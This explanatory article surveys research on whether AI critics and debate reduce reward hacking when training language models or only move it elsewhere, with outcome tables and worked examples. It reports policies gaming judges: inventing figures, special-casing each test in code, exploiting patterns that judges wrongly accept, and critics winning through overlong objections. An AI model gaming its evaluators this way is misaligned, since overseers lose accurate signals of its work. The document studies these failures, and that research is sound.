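# Measuring whether critique assistance reduces overoptimization or only displaces it

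## Judges, critics and the problem of optimizing against them

Critique assistance is a method for helping whoever scores an AI model's outputs. Before giving a verdict, the scorer reads objections written by another model. The method matters most during training, when an algorithm pushes the model towards whatever the scorer rewards, including the scorer's mistakes. Good objections can remove some of those mistakes, but they can also leave others in place or add new ones, which the model can then exploit instead.

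### The training loop

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe a training loop in which a language model, the policy, writes solutions to competition-style mathematics questions. A second, weaker model, the judge, reads each question and solution and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The reward is the share of favourable votes, so six votes out of eight earn 0.75. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make solutions with higher rewards more likely, and the loop repeats with new questions while the judge stays the same.

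In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and a reward model that learns to predict their preferences does the scoring. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the people with an AI judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, gives a practical reason for the switch. Many tasks have no automatic check, and a single attempt by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), too much for a person to judge quickly. Developers can also use best-of-n selection, a substitute for training that takes less compute, in which they draw n outputs from the policy and keep the one that the judge scores highest.

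The judge reward, which many papers call the proxy reward, is the score the judge gives. The true reward is the quality the developers want. In the mathematics loop, that quality is correctness, and Kenton and colleagues could measure it because they had an answer key, which they kept out of the training they were testing. Developers have no such key for the tasks where they most need a judge.

Suppose a company trains a policy to summarize long reports, and the judge, short of time, skims each summary and rarely opens the report. Early on, the policy learns to put the main finding first and quote the relevant figures. These habits please the judge and would please any reader, so judge reward and true reward rise together. Once the easy gains run out, the judge still scores a summary with a precise figure in every sentence above one that describes the report as vague, and doesn't look the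 figures up. The policy therefore drifts towards inventing figures, and judge reward keeps rising while the summaries get worse.

Overoptimization is an instance of Goodhart's law, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes in its usual form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The paper uses the term for the point at which further optimization against a learned judge harms the true objective. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it more strictly, as the regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. Gaming, which most papers call reward hacking, is a looser term for raising judge reward without raising true reward. A policy can game its judge well before it overoptimizes. For example, summaries that gain one invented figure but lose three real mistakes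 show gaming, yet they are still better than before.

The flaws a policy exploits depend on the judge. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that policies trained on human preferences tend to exploit surface traits such as an authoritative tone, while those trained against an AI judge pick up its blind spots and linguistic biases. Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesize that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training process prevents it. A smarter judge may therefore not be enough, though it would presumably have fewer flaws. Adding a critic is one possible way to prevent the policy from finding them.

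### Adding a critic

A critic is a model that writes objections to the policy's output. A judge who reads these objections before deciding is an assisted judge. In the summarizing example, the critic could point out an invented figure and name the page of the report where the real one should be.

The simplest arrangement is a single critique. In the version that Kenton and colleagues trained, the critic sees the policy's solution and writes a short attack on it, and the judge reads both. If the policy earns a reward of r, the critic earns 1 − r. One model plays both the policy and the critic under different prompts. The researchers tried instructing the critic either to confirm correct solutions and object only to material flaws, or to present the strongest evidence against every solution.

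A debate goes on for longer. After the critique, the policy writes a rebuttal, and the judge reads the whole exchange. The extra turn gives the policy a chance to defend a correct answer against a false objection. It also gives the policy a second text with which to win the judge over. (Kenton and colleagues apply the word debate to the single critique as well, since there too the two sides compete for the verdict.)

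A judge can also write its own critique before its verdict. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, covers many such systems. Their written assessments give a score, such as 3 out of 5, or rank one response above another, and can include reasons and suggested fixes. No second party benefits from finding a flaw, and the critique may well omit errors that the judge would have missed anyway. On the other hand, no opponent's rhetoric could mislead the judge.

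When the critic is separate from the policy, its critiques may be used only to provide the training signal. Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the policy's first answer after training. They accept that the critic may lie, and compare it to a highly motivated defense attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. They want the policy's first answer to be correct and aligned, and training with a critic of doubtful honesty could in principle achieve that.

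Researchers hope critiques will help judges because finding a flaw is harder than checking one that somebody has pointed out. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bug in a program. In one of the paper's test tasks, the policy must choose true or false for a set of variables so that every clause of a logical formula holds. A critique names one clause that fails, and the reader has to check only that clause.

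They connect this with computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by how hard they are to solve and to check. A judge who can merely recognize a good answer can supervise problems in the class known as NP. With a critic, the same judge can reach a harder class, one level up in what theorists call the polynomial hierarchy. There the task is to find an answer to which no valid objection exists, and the judge needs only to recognize a valid objection when one appears. Each further round of argument adds a level. This reasoning has had some influence on research plans: *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025)

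, places more hope in improving oversight through debate than in controlling how models generalize, and cites debate's theoretical properties as the reason.

The theory assumes a critic of unlimited ability, which finds an objection whenever one exists, but real critics miss some. Saunders and colleagues add that a critic cannot help with a flaw it cannot put into words, and that some objections are as hard to check as the answer itself. For example, an objection to a plan for solving climate change may depend on a complex economic question, which in turn involves the effects of climate change. They also observe that a misleading critique of a good output can look just like a sound critique of a poor one.

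### Early experiments on finding flaws

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested the asymmetry on people. They trained models on human-written critiques, then asked hired labelers to find as many faults as possible in summaries, each of which answered a question about one aspect of a passage. Some summaries came from the model, some from people writing honestly, and some from people who had deliberately planted a flaw that was hard to detect. For each kind, one labeler worked alone and another saw eight model-written critiques, minus any duplicates.

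Labelers with assistance found about 50% more faults. On the model's own summaries, unassisted labelers found something to criticize in 54% of cases and assisted labelers in 78%, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale. Ratings could have fallen because labelers made unwarranted complaints after reading the critiques, so the flaws planted in misleading summaries are better evidence. Assisted labelers found those flaws 45% of the time and unassisted labelers 27%. The people who wrote those summaries considered 71% of the assisted labelers' critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted labelers' critiques.

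Saunders and colleagues also found that, on summaries, models were better at telling that an answer was flawed than at stating the flaw, and larger models did not close the gap. In an appendix they label highly speculative, they warn that if a policy can produce poor outputs whose faults the critic cannot explain, optimizing against critique-based labels will favour outputs that look good to people but are poor. They came closest to testing this with best-of-n selection, keeping the answer with the least damaging critique. Choosing among four answers beat choosing among two. Choosing among eight may have done worse than choosing among four, though the data were noisy. They left training on assisted evaluations for future work.

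Two years later, also at OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024) moved to real programming tasks and trained the critic itself, CriticGPT, with RLHF. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded each one. They then ranked critiques of the altered code, and those rankings supplied the training signal. The records let raters see whether a critique had caught the inserted bug.

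CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each example. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The researchers also ran the critic over ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of those cases judged that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second reviewer lowered the rating to a similar degree for only 6% of answers first rated flawless. The difference mixes two effects, because the critic both selected the answers for a second review and supplied criticism that could influence the reviewer.

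The critics also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. People working with CriticGPT fell in between. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between the two would produce the best policy. Finding out would have required a separate round of data collection and training for each setting, which was too expensive.

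Both experiments measured how well an assisted person finds flaws, but neither trained a policy against the assisted judge. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal test would compare the final policies that RLHF produces with and without critique assistance. They assumed instead that catching more bugs leads to better training data and so to a better policy, but noted that this could fail if critics remove some human biases and introduce new, consistent ones. The inserted bugs do not reproduce training pressure either. Contractors tried to pick bugs that an AI critic would miss in at least one of three attempts, whereas a policy in training earns reward, over thousands of updates, for whatever gets past the critic and the judge together.

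### Approving one step at a time

An agent that works in several steps can also game its judge by using an early step to make a later one easier to pass. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) gave a model a two-step coding task. It wrote tests for a program and earned reward if they were valid and correct, then wrote the program and earned reward for passing them. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which credits the first step with rewards from the second, led to correct but trivial tests and to code that did badly on better tests kept out of training. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains each step only on its own reward, which includes an overseer's opinion of how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. The overseer must not base this approval on what the step later leads to. A step therefore earns nothing extra for setting up an easy reward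 later, which removes the incentive for multi-step schemes, but the agent still has an incentive to make the current step look good. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report in *MONA*, a blog post on the same work, that their agent sometimes wrote a long if-else statement with a special case for each test.

For that reason the MONA researchers recommend combining their method with scalable oversight, a family of techniques, including debate, that help a judge evaluate work that is hard to check. A commenter on the blog post suggested that, for every action, one model could argue in favour, another could argue against, and a third could decide. The same commenter asked whether such training would simply teach the models to hack the judges.

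That worry applies to every form of critique assistance. A critic corrects some of the judge's mistakes, and the policy then trains against the mistakes that remain. If the old kinds of gaming become rarer, the policy may be doing better work, or it may have shifted to errors that the critic overlooks or to arguments that prevail over the critic's objections when they shouldn't. The question is how to measure which has happened, and what experiments up to late 2026 show.

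## What counts as reducing the gaming and what counts as moving it

When a policy stops inventing figures after a critic is added to the training loop, developers need to know what would have happened without the critic. The fair comparison is with a second policy, trained from the same starting model and just as hard against the unassisted judge. The untrained model is a poor baseline because training without a critic also changes how often each error occurs. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) bases a set of definitions on this kind of comparison between two optimized policies, though for a simpler kind of fix than a critic.

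### The possible outcomes of a fix

Reward models often favour long answers. A developer who notices this can subtract a length penalty from the reward, which makes length the targeted feature. A feature is any measurable property of an output, and Lamparth and colleagues call it spurious if changing it alone leaves the expected true reward the same. Length, an assertive tone and stated confidence can all be spurious. Such features tend to correlate with one another, and sometimes with quality, so a fix aimed at one can shift the others.

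To classify a fix, Lamparth and colleagues compare the policy optimized for the original reward with the one optimized for the corrected reward. They measure the change in average true reward between the two, and the drift, or change in average value, of every spurious feature that the fix did not target. In the summarizing example, if the developer stops the judge from rewarding precise figures for their own sake and tone is the only other spurious feature, the drift to measure is the change in tone's average value.

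| Outcome | True reward | Untargeted features | The summaries after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | No drift | More accurate, with the same tone |
| Contaminated success | Rises | Drift | More accurate, but more assertive |
| Neutral substitution | Unchanged | Drift | More assertive and no more accurate |
| Harmful substitution | Falls | Drift | More assertive and less accurate |
| Overcorrection | Falls | No drift | Missing real figures that readers needed |
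| No effect | Unchanged | No drift | As accurate and as assertive as before |

A developer who measures only quality can't tell success from contaminated success, in which quality improves but the policy has begun to exploit another weakness of the judge. The difference matters because further training may make the policy exploit that weakness more.

A penalty can overcorrect because it is too strong, in which case a weaker one would have improved on the original reward. It can also overcorrect because the penalized feature carried real information, as precise figures often do, and then no weaker penalty helps. Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying a range of strengths to find out which has happened.

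Their last category is sensitivity to the audit set, a fixed collection of outputs on which developers examine the judge. Developers can use this set to estimate how strongly the judge favours a feature, and then subtract that amount from the reward. A fix is audit-sensitive if two audit sets lead to corrections with different outcomes in the table. In one simulation, Lamparth and colleagues changed only the average value of the targeted feature in the audit set, and the outcome went from harmful substitution to contaminated success. The estimated bias had changed sign, so the correction now rewarded the feature more.

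Displacement occurs when one kind of gaming falls but the fix causes another to rise. The policy can still improve overall, as in contaminated success, or it can get worse. This definition is narrower than the drift in the table, because Lamparth and colleagues count any change in an untargeted feature, including a fall.

It is hard to establish that blocking one form of gaming caused another to appear. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) fine-tuned a small model to produce worthless answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:", at chosen rates. They then trained it on mathematics problems against AI judges that sometimes accepted these answers. In four of their runs, the model started with two such patterns, one that it produced more often and one that the judge accepted more readily. It always exploited the more frequent pattern first, but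 in three of the four runs the other had replaced it by step 300, although nobody had patched anything. If a developer had blocked the first pattern halfway through one of those three runs, the rise of the second would have looked like displacement, even though it would have happened without the patch. Only a comparison run of the same length without the patch could show whether the patch caused the change.

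### Why a fixed set of outputs cannot settle the question

Training two policies is expensive, and developers would rather assess a fix by checking the judge on an audit set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this can fail however good the audit is. Their proof relies on a standard formula for what optimization does to a policy. Training usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty, which is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from the starting policy's. The best policy under that objective gives each output a share proportional to

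starting share × exp(reward / β).

A small β lets the policy move far towards whatever the judge rewards.

The impossibility theorem holds constant the audit set, the judge's original reward, the fix, the true reward, the list of features and β, and varies only the starting policy. Depending on that policy, the same fix can produce success, contaminated success, harmful substitution or overcorrection. Every score computed on the audit set is identical in all four cases, including ranking accuracy, win rates, correlations with the true reward and any combination of these. The scores therefore can't distinguish the four outcomes, even if the true reward of every audited output is known.

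The proof describes each output by three numbers, which one can think of as length, confidence and quality. Each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The three are independent in the audit set, but length may be correlated with the other two in a starting policy. The true reward is quality alone. The judge's reward is the sum of all three numbers, and the fix subtracts length from it. The formula then implies that rewarding length raises average length by 1/β and shifts average quality by r/β, where r is the correlation between length and quality in the starting policy. When the fix removes the reward for length, average quality therefore changes by −r/β and average confidence by −s/β, where s is the correlation between length and confidence in the starting policy.

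The four cases come from choosing r and s. If long outputs tend to be poor (r = −½), rewarding length was lowering quality, so the fix raises the true reward. This is success if s = 0 and contaminated success if s = ½. If long outputs tend to be good (r = ½) and s = 0, the same fix lowers the true reward, which is overcorrection. A small positive r with s = ½ gives harmful substitution. In the proof's examples of drift (s = ½), confidence falls, which would not count as displacement. Setting s to −½ makes confidence rise by the same amount without changing the rest of the argument, so the theorem covers displacement too.

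The audit doesn't refer to the starting policy, so changing that policy can't change any audit score. The theorem shows that changing the policy can still change the outcome, even from success to harm. It doesn't show how often real fixes behave like this, and it requires an audit set that differs from the starting policy's outputs. If the audit set is a sample of those outputs and β is known, developers can reweight the sample with the formula and estimate where optimization will lead. Lamparth and colleagues warn that the estimate becomes unreliable when the optimized policy concentrates on outputs that the starting policy rarely produces. An error that occurs once in 10,000 starting outputs may be missing from the sample.

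Experiments by Lyu and colleagues show how much the starting policy can matter. They ran the same judge against three starting policies, which produced the worthless patterns at different rates. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was the first to be exploited in only one of the three runs. A better predictor was exposure, the rate at which the starting policy produces a pattern multiplied by the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it. In all 12 of the main runs where the policy exploited something, it started with the pattern that had the highest exposure. The judge's false-acceptance rate alone predicted the right pattern in six of them. Four further runs imitated a patch by using a rule to reject one pattern. Predictions recorded before training were correct about which pattern would be exploited first in three of those four.

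These conditions were artificial, because the researchers had to plant the patterns to make exploitation happen at all. Only 19 of the 174,760 responses they sampled from the original model contained one. A policy that seldom produces a given error has little chance to learn that the error is rewarded, however readily the judge accepts it. An audit of the judge alone will not show whether the policy is likely to learn the error.

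Lamparth and colleagues pair the impossibility theorem with a sufficiency theorem. If developers also have the outputs of both optimized policies, can measure the true reward on them, and have a list of the spurious features, they can always identify the correct row of the table. This is because each row depends only on how averages change between the two policies, and developers can compute those averages from the outputs. The theorem nearly restates the definitions, but developers can use it to decide what data to collect.

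Measurements are noisy, so a version for finite samples treats a change as real only if it exceeds a margin based on its standard error. It reports drift if the change in any feature exceeds its margin, without correcting for the number of features tested. A long list will therefore produce some false alarms, which Lamparth and colleagues accept in exchange for missing fewer cases. Averages can also hide changes, for instance if a policy becomes overconfident on half of its answers and underconfident on the rest. A feature missing from the list can drift unnoticed, so a clean result shows only "no substitution within the measured panel".

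### A length penalty and a survey of published fixes

To see whether substitution happens in ordinary training, Lamparth and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter language model against a widely used reward model. They did four runs with no length penalty, four with a penalty of four points of reward per hundred tokens, and four with a penalty of eight. Average length fell, as intended, from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the largest. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed at about 0.61.

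On TriviaQA, where the model must produce the answer itself, accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while the probability the model assigned to its own answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Training without the penalty left both accuracy and confidence unchanged from the original model, so the penalty was responsible. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model changed its answer when a user pushed back, did not change significantly.

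Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution, with accuracy on open questions as the true reward and confidence as the feature that drifted. The evidence is stronger for the fall in accuracy, although its size is uncertain (the 95% interval at the strongest penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52). The rise in confidence is small, and they did not directly test whether it happened because the reward model scores confident answers higher. They infer this from earlier findings that reward models give hedged answers lower scores, and from the fact that hedging adds words. If the rise in confidence were incidental, the result would look more like overcorrection. They also used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

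A second experiment shows that reward models can pass an audit for length bias while the bias persists among responses to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published correction for length bias to five reward models, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses to a prompt. Across all responses pooled together, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But selection compares only responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. In comparisons that adjusted for length, correcting the reward model led to worse choices for two of the five models and better choices for two, all by small margins.

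Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to certify success. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from their own tests. Another 12 reported better results after training or selection but tracked few or no other features. Length was the feature most often tracked, and no work measured how much confidence the optimized policy expressed. The remaining 13 did not isolate the fix's effect on the true reward after optimization. Many of these fixes may well have worked, but the published measurements can't distinguish a fix that reduced the problem from one that moved it elsewhere.

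### What carries over to critics

The table of outcomes applies easily to critique assistance. Lamparth and colleagues extend their sufficiency theorem to methods that change the training data or objective without editing a reward directly. They note that the proof doesn't depend on how the second policy was produced. The second policy can therefore be one trained with a critic, which developers can compare with one trained without.

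The list of features does need to change for critics. A critic looks for errors, such as a faulty step in a proof. An error lowers the true reward by itself, so the strict definition doesn't count it as a spurious feature, and a rise in such errors would appear only as a fall in the true reward or a smaller gain. It makes more sense to list the kinds of error that the judge tends to accept and record how the rate of each changes. A later section covers how to choose these categories. A critic may also have no single target, since it can object to many kinds of error. Ensembles of reward models have no targeted feature either, and Lamparth and colleagues classified them loosely by their results.

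The impossibility theorem doesn't apply directly to critique assistance, because it concerns a fix that removes one named feature from the reward by the same rule for every output, while a critic changes the judge's decisions case by case. The critic may expose a faulty step in one solution and miss the same fault in the next, and the judge may not believe it. If the critic is trained alongside the policy, the reward keeps changing, so the formula for optimizing a fixed reward no longer gives the end point of training. Audit sensitivity has only a loose counterpart in critique assistance. A critic that works from a prompt alone has no audit set, but one trained on a particular set of flaws, as CriticGPT was on inserted bugs, might produce a different outcome if it were trained on other flaws.

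Lamparth and colleagues point out that removing a bias usually changes the spread of the rewards, and that halving the spread has the same effect as doubling β. This complicates both kinds of fix. A critic that makes the judge more decisive would spread the rewards out, so the policy would move further at the same β, and some of the difference between the two policies could come from that extra pressure.

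### An illustration with two flaws

An invented example shows how a critic can lead to several of these outcomes. Suppose 60% of a starting policy's outputs are correct, 25% contain flaw A and 15% contain flaw B. The judge accepts correct outputs with probability 0.80 and flawed outputs with probability 0.90, because both flaws make an answer look more convincing. The reward is the probability of acceptance, the true reward is the share of correct outputs, and β is 0.05.

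Without a critic, the judge gives the right verdict on 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.52 of the starting outputs. Optimization multiplies each share by exp(acceptance rate / 0.05). Only relative weights matter, so correct outputs can have a factor of 1 and outputs with either flaw a factor of exp((0.90 − 0.80) / 0.05) = exp(2), or about 7.39. The weights are then 0.60 for correct outputs, 0.25 × 7.39 = 1.85 for flaw A and 0.15 × 7.39 = 1.11 for flaw B, which add up to 3.56. After optimization, 0.60 / 3.56, or 17%, of outputs are correct.

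Adding a critic that exposes flaw A lowers the judge's probability of accepting that flaw to 0.10. Accuracy on the starting outputs rises to 0.48 + 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.015 = 0.72. The factor for flaw A drops to exp(−14), less than one in a million, so the flaw almost disappears. The remaining weights are 0.60 for correct outputs and 1.11 for outputs with flaw B. They add up to 1.71, so correct outputs now make up 35% and outputs with flaw B make up 65%.

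Finally, suppose the critic never mentions flaw B, and the judge takes its silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, so acceptance of flaw B rises from 0.90 to 0.96. Accuracy on the starting outputs is 0.48 + 0.225 + 0.15 × 0.04 = 0.711, still far better than without a critic. But the factor for flaw B rises to exp(0.16 / 0.05) = exp(3.2), or about 24.5, and its weight is 3.68. After optimization, correct outputs make up only 0.60 / 4.28, or 14%, of the total.

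| | No critic | Critic exposes flaw A | Critic's silence also helps flaw B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy on starting outputs | 52% | 72% | 71% |
| Correct after optimization | 17% | 35% | 14% |
| Flaw A after optimization | 52% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Flaw B after optimization | 31% | 65% | 86% |

If flaw B counts as an untargeted feature, the middle column is a contaminated success and the last is harmful substitution, though both involve displacement. When the critic only exposes flaw A, correct outputs and outputs with flaw B replace those with flaw A. Both become about 2.1 times as common as without a critic, so there are still about 1.8 outputs with flaw B for every correct one. When the judge takes the critic's silence as a sign that an output is good, that ratio rises to about six. Tracking the ratio as well as the percentages would show whether the critic has made flaw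 B more rewarding or only made flaw A less common.

The example also shows why the starting policy matters for a critic, although the theorem doesn't formally cover critics. Suppose the developers keep the original outputs as a fixed audit set and keep the critic whose silence helps flaw B, but train a different starting policy, with 60% correct outputs, 38% with flaw A and 2% with flaw B. Without the critic, optimization again leaves 17% of outputs correct. With it, the weight of flaw B is 0.02 × 24.5 = 0.49, and 0.60 / 1.09, or 55%, of outputs end up correct. The critic now helps a lot, even though it raises judge accuracy on the audit set from 52% to 71%, exactly as before.

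The arithmetic is easy only because the example specifies every error and its acceptance rate in advance. In practice, developers don't fully know either. Experiments also show that a judge's accuracy poorly predicts the results of training, as the next section discusses.

### Gaming in the critique and gaming that is only delayed

A critique can itself mislead the judge, and the table doesn't cover this outcome. Lamparth and colleagues define features as properties of the policy's output, but an assisted judge also reads the critique. In early experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the critic won on almost all prompts by writing much longer critiques, which exploited the judge's preference for long texts. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left the critic less room for a detailed objection. Kenton and colleagues think training with debate will probably produce a critic that games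 the judge unless something restrains the players.

Gaming of this kind mainly produces false rejections, in which the judge fails a good output because of a bad objection. This can hurt the policy, because correct work no longer gets more reward than incorrect work, but it doesn't always. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent research by Wells and colleagues in which the policy became more accurate even as the critic exploited the judge with spurious critiques. Developers who keep only the policy's answer might accept that result, but if people will also read the critiques, spurious objections are themselves harmful. Either way, evaluations should measure the critique separately, including its length and how often it persuades the judge to reject a correct output. In a longer debate, they should measure the policy's rebuttal in the same way.

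A critic may also delay gaming without preventing it. Suppose that, with the example's original starting policy, a critic lowers the acceptance of both flaws from 0.90 to 0.82. At β = 0.05, this raises the share of correct outputs from 17% to 50%. But the judge still accepts flawed outputs more often than correct ones, by 0.02. If β falls to 0.01, each flaw again gets a factor of exp(0.02 / 0.01) = exp(2), and the result is exactly the policy that emerged without a critic at β = 0.05. The critic cut the judge's bias to a fifth, so the same policy emerges when β is one fifth as large. To prevent this, the critic would have to bring the acceptance of every flaw the policy can produce down to the level of correct outputs or below.

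The comparison behind the table fixes one value of β, so it can't detect a delay. Developers would need to repeat it under increasing optimization pressure, or keep training for longer. Kenton and colleagues found that the judge's agreement with the answer key "remains stable for much longer" with a critic than without one. A run of limited length can't show whether the critic removed the incentive to game the judge or the policy hadn't yet found the errors that still earned reward.

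## Why a more accurate assisted judge can still train a worse policy

Before starting two training runs, developers can test a critic on existing outputs whose correctness they know, comparing the judge's accuracy with and without critiques. The impossibility theorem and the example with two flaws showed that, in principle, a judge can become more accurate with critiques and still fail to train a better policy. Experiments on judges and reward models show more specifically what accuracy fails to measure and how useful it still is.

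### Testing a critic on known answers

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran such a test in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution. The same model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model then judged the solution. Automatic tests or a hidden answer supplied the gold label. The main baseline was consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its solution and there is no critic.

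The researchers scored each judge by its macro-F1. The F1 score for correct solutions combines the share of the judge's accepted solutions that were correct with the share of correct solutions that the judge accepted. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for incorrect solutions. Debate raised macro-F1 in three of the five pairings of models. The last two columns of the table give the share of reviewed, correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the solution itself. Each range spans two versions of the format, with and without extra speeches.

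| Strong model / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

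In the three pairings that benefited from a critic, the critic was better at classifying solutions than a judge who saw only the solution. In the other two, the critic had no useful advantage, and the judges did much less checking when they had one. They accepted the critic's opinion as evidence and summarized it, while the judges that benefited tested it. Every model in the study was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this gap, a common reason to expect critics to help, did not predict which pairings would benefit.

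With five pairings, this is only a plausible hypothesis. Both conditions failed in the same two cases, so the data can't show which one mattered, or whether the stronger models simply did better at everything. The size of the gain also depended on the prompt. A simpler instruction to the judge cut the first figure in the table from 14.0 points to 7.3.

The measured benefit of a critic also depends on the baseline. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a blog post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal that adds mathematics problems, reports that the gpt-oss judge had a macro-F1 of 0.746 with debate, 0.682 with consultancy, and 0.750 when it saw only the solution. The critic made up for the harm done by the proposer's advocacy but added nothing beyond that. In an ordinary training loop the judge reads only the solution, so a developer who compared debate with consultancy would credit the critic with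 a gain that would not occur in training.

The experiments produced verdicts, but nobody trained a policy on them. Elasky and colleagues say that better labels don't guarantee a better or more robust policy.

### Two kinds of mistake in one number

Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because plain accuracy overstates a judge's skill when most outputs are of one kind. A judge that approved every one of Opus 4.6's puzzle solutions would be right 60.8% of the time, though its approval would carry no information. Its macro-F1 would be only 0.378. On a set in which 90% of the solutions were correct, the same judge would reach 90% accuracy. A critic that only made the judge approve more often could therefore look helpful or harmful depending on the share of correct solutions in the test set.

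A commenter on the blog post objected that macro-F1 is also biased, because it favours judges who divide their verdicts more evenly. In response, Elasky and colleagues recalculated their results with Youden's J and still found gains. Youden's J is the share of correct outputs the judge accepts minus the share of incorrect outputs it accepts, so a judge that guesses scores zero however often it accepts. For the larger Qwen pairing on code, debate raised plain accuracy by 7.6 points and balanced accuracy, which gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight, by 14.3.

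If acceptance earns a reward of 1 during training and rejection earns 0, Youden's J is the average reward for a correct output minus the average reward for an incorrect one. This difference pushes the policy towards correct outputs, and it can shrink while accuracy grows. Suppose 80% of outputs are correct, and the unassisted judge accepts 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the incorrect ones. Its accuracy is 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.76, and J is 0.40. If a reassuring critic raises the two acceptance rates to 95% and 70%, accuracy rises to 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.82, but J falls to 0.25. If the judge treated all incorrect outputs alike, the optimization formula from the previous section would give a smaller share of correct outputs with this critic than without it, at every value of β.

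False acceptances and false rejections count equally in J, but they may not be equally harmful. Elasky and colleagues argue that a false acceptance teaches the policy that flawed reasoning is rewarded, while a false rejection only withholds a reward. This is plausible because a policy can learn to mass-produce whichever incorrect output the judge accepts, whereas after a false rejection it can often find another correct answer that the judge accepts. The argument is weaker when the judge rejects most good work, since the policy then has little to learn from. In the three pairings that improved, debate cut the rate of false acceptances by 7.3 to 10.0 points and left the rate of false rejections about the same. This is more encouraging than an equal gain in accuracy from accepting more good solutions. AI judges also tend to need this correction. Among the three best small judges in *SLMJury*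 (2026), roughly 60–65% of mistakes were false acceptances.

### Judges who trust the critic too much

Where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's own. The judge had adopted the critic's verdicts, including the wrong ones. For the larger Qwen pairing, Elasky and colleagues report that the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. They suspect that the judge was mostly rubber-stamping, despite instructions to verify the solution for itself. The high rates of checking in the table seem to conflict with this, though a judge can work through a solution and still defer to a confident critic. Part of the drop must also come from the problems themselves, since those the critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too. Even so, if a policy finds answers that the critic wrongly approves, the judge will often approve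 them as well.

People over-rely on AI assistance too. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reviews earlier work and reports that explanations tend to make people follow an AI system more often, whether it is right or wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions that an AI model was unsure about. Showing them the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model's first choice was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and could have been chance.

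In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. Each of 192 participants answered four difficult questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of the invented language Lojban, and could consult a chatbot that was correct on exactly three of them. Participants reached 71% accuracy with its help, but would have scored 75% by agreeing with it every time. Always agreeing therefore scores higher on accuracy, the usual measure, than trying to judge the answers. But a judge who always agrees accepts everything and gives a policy nothing to learn from.

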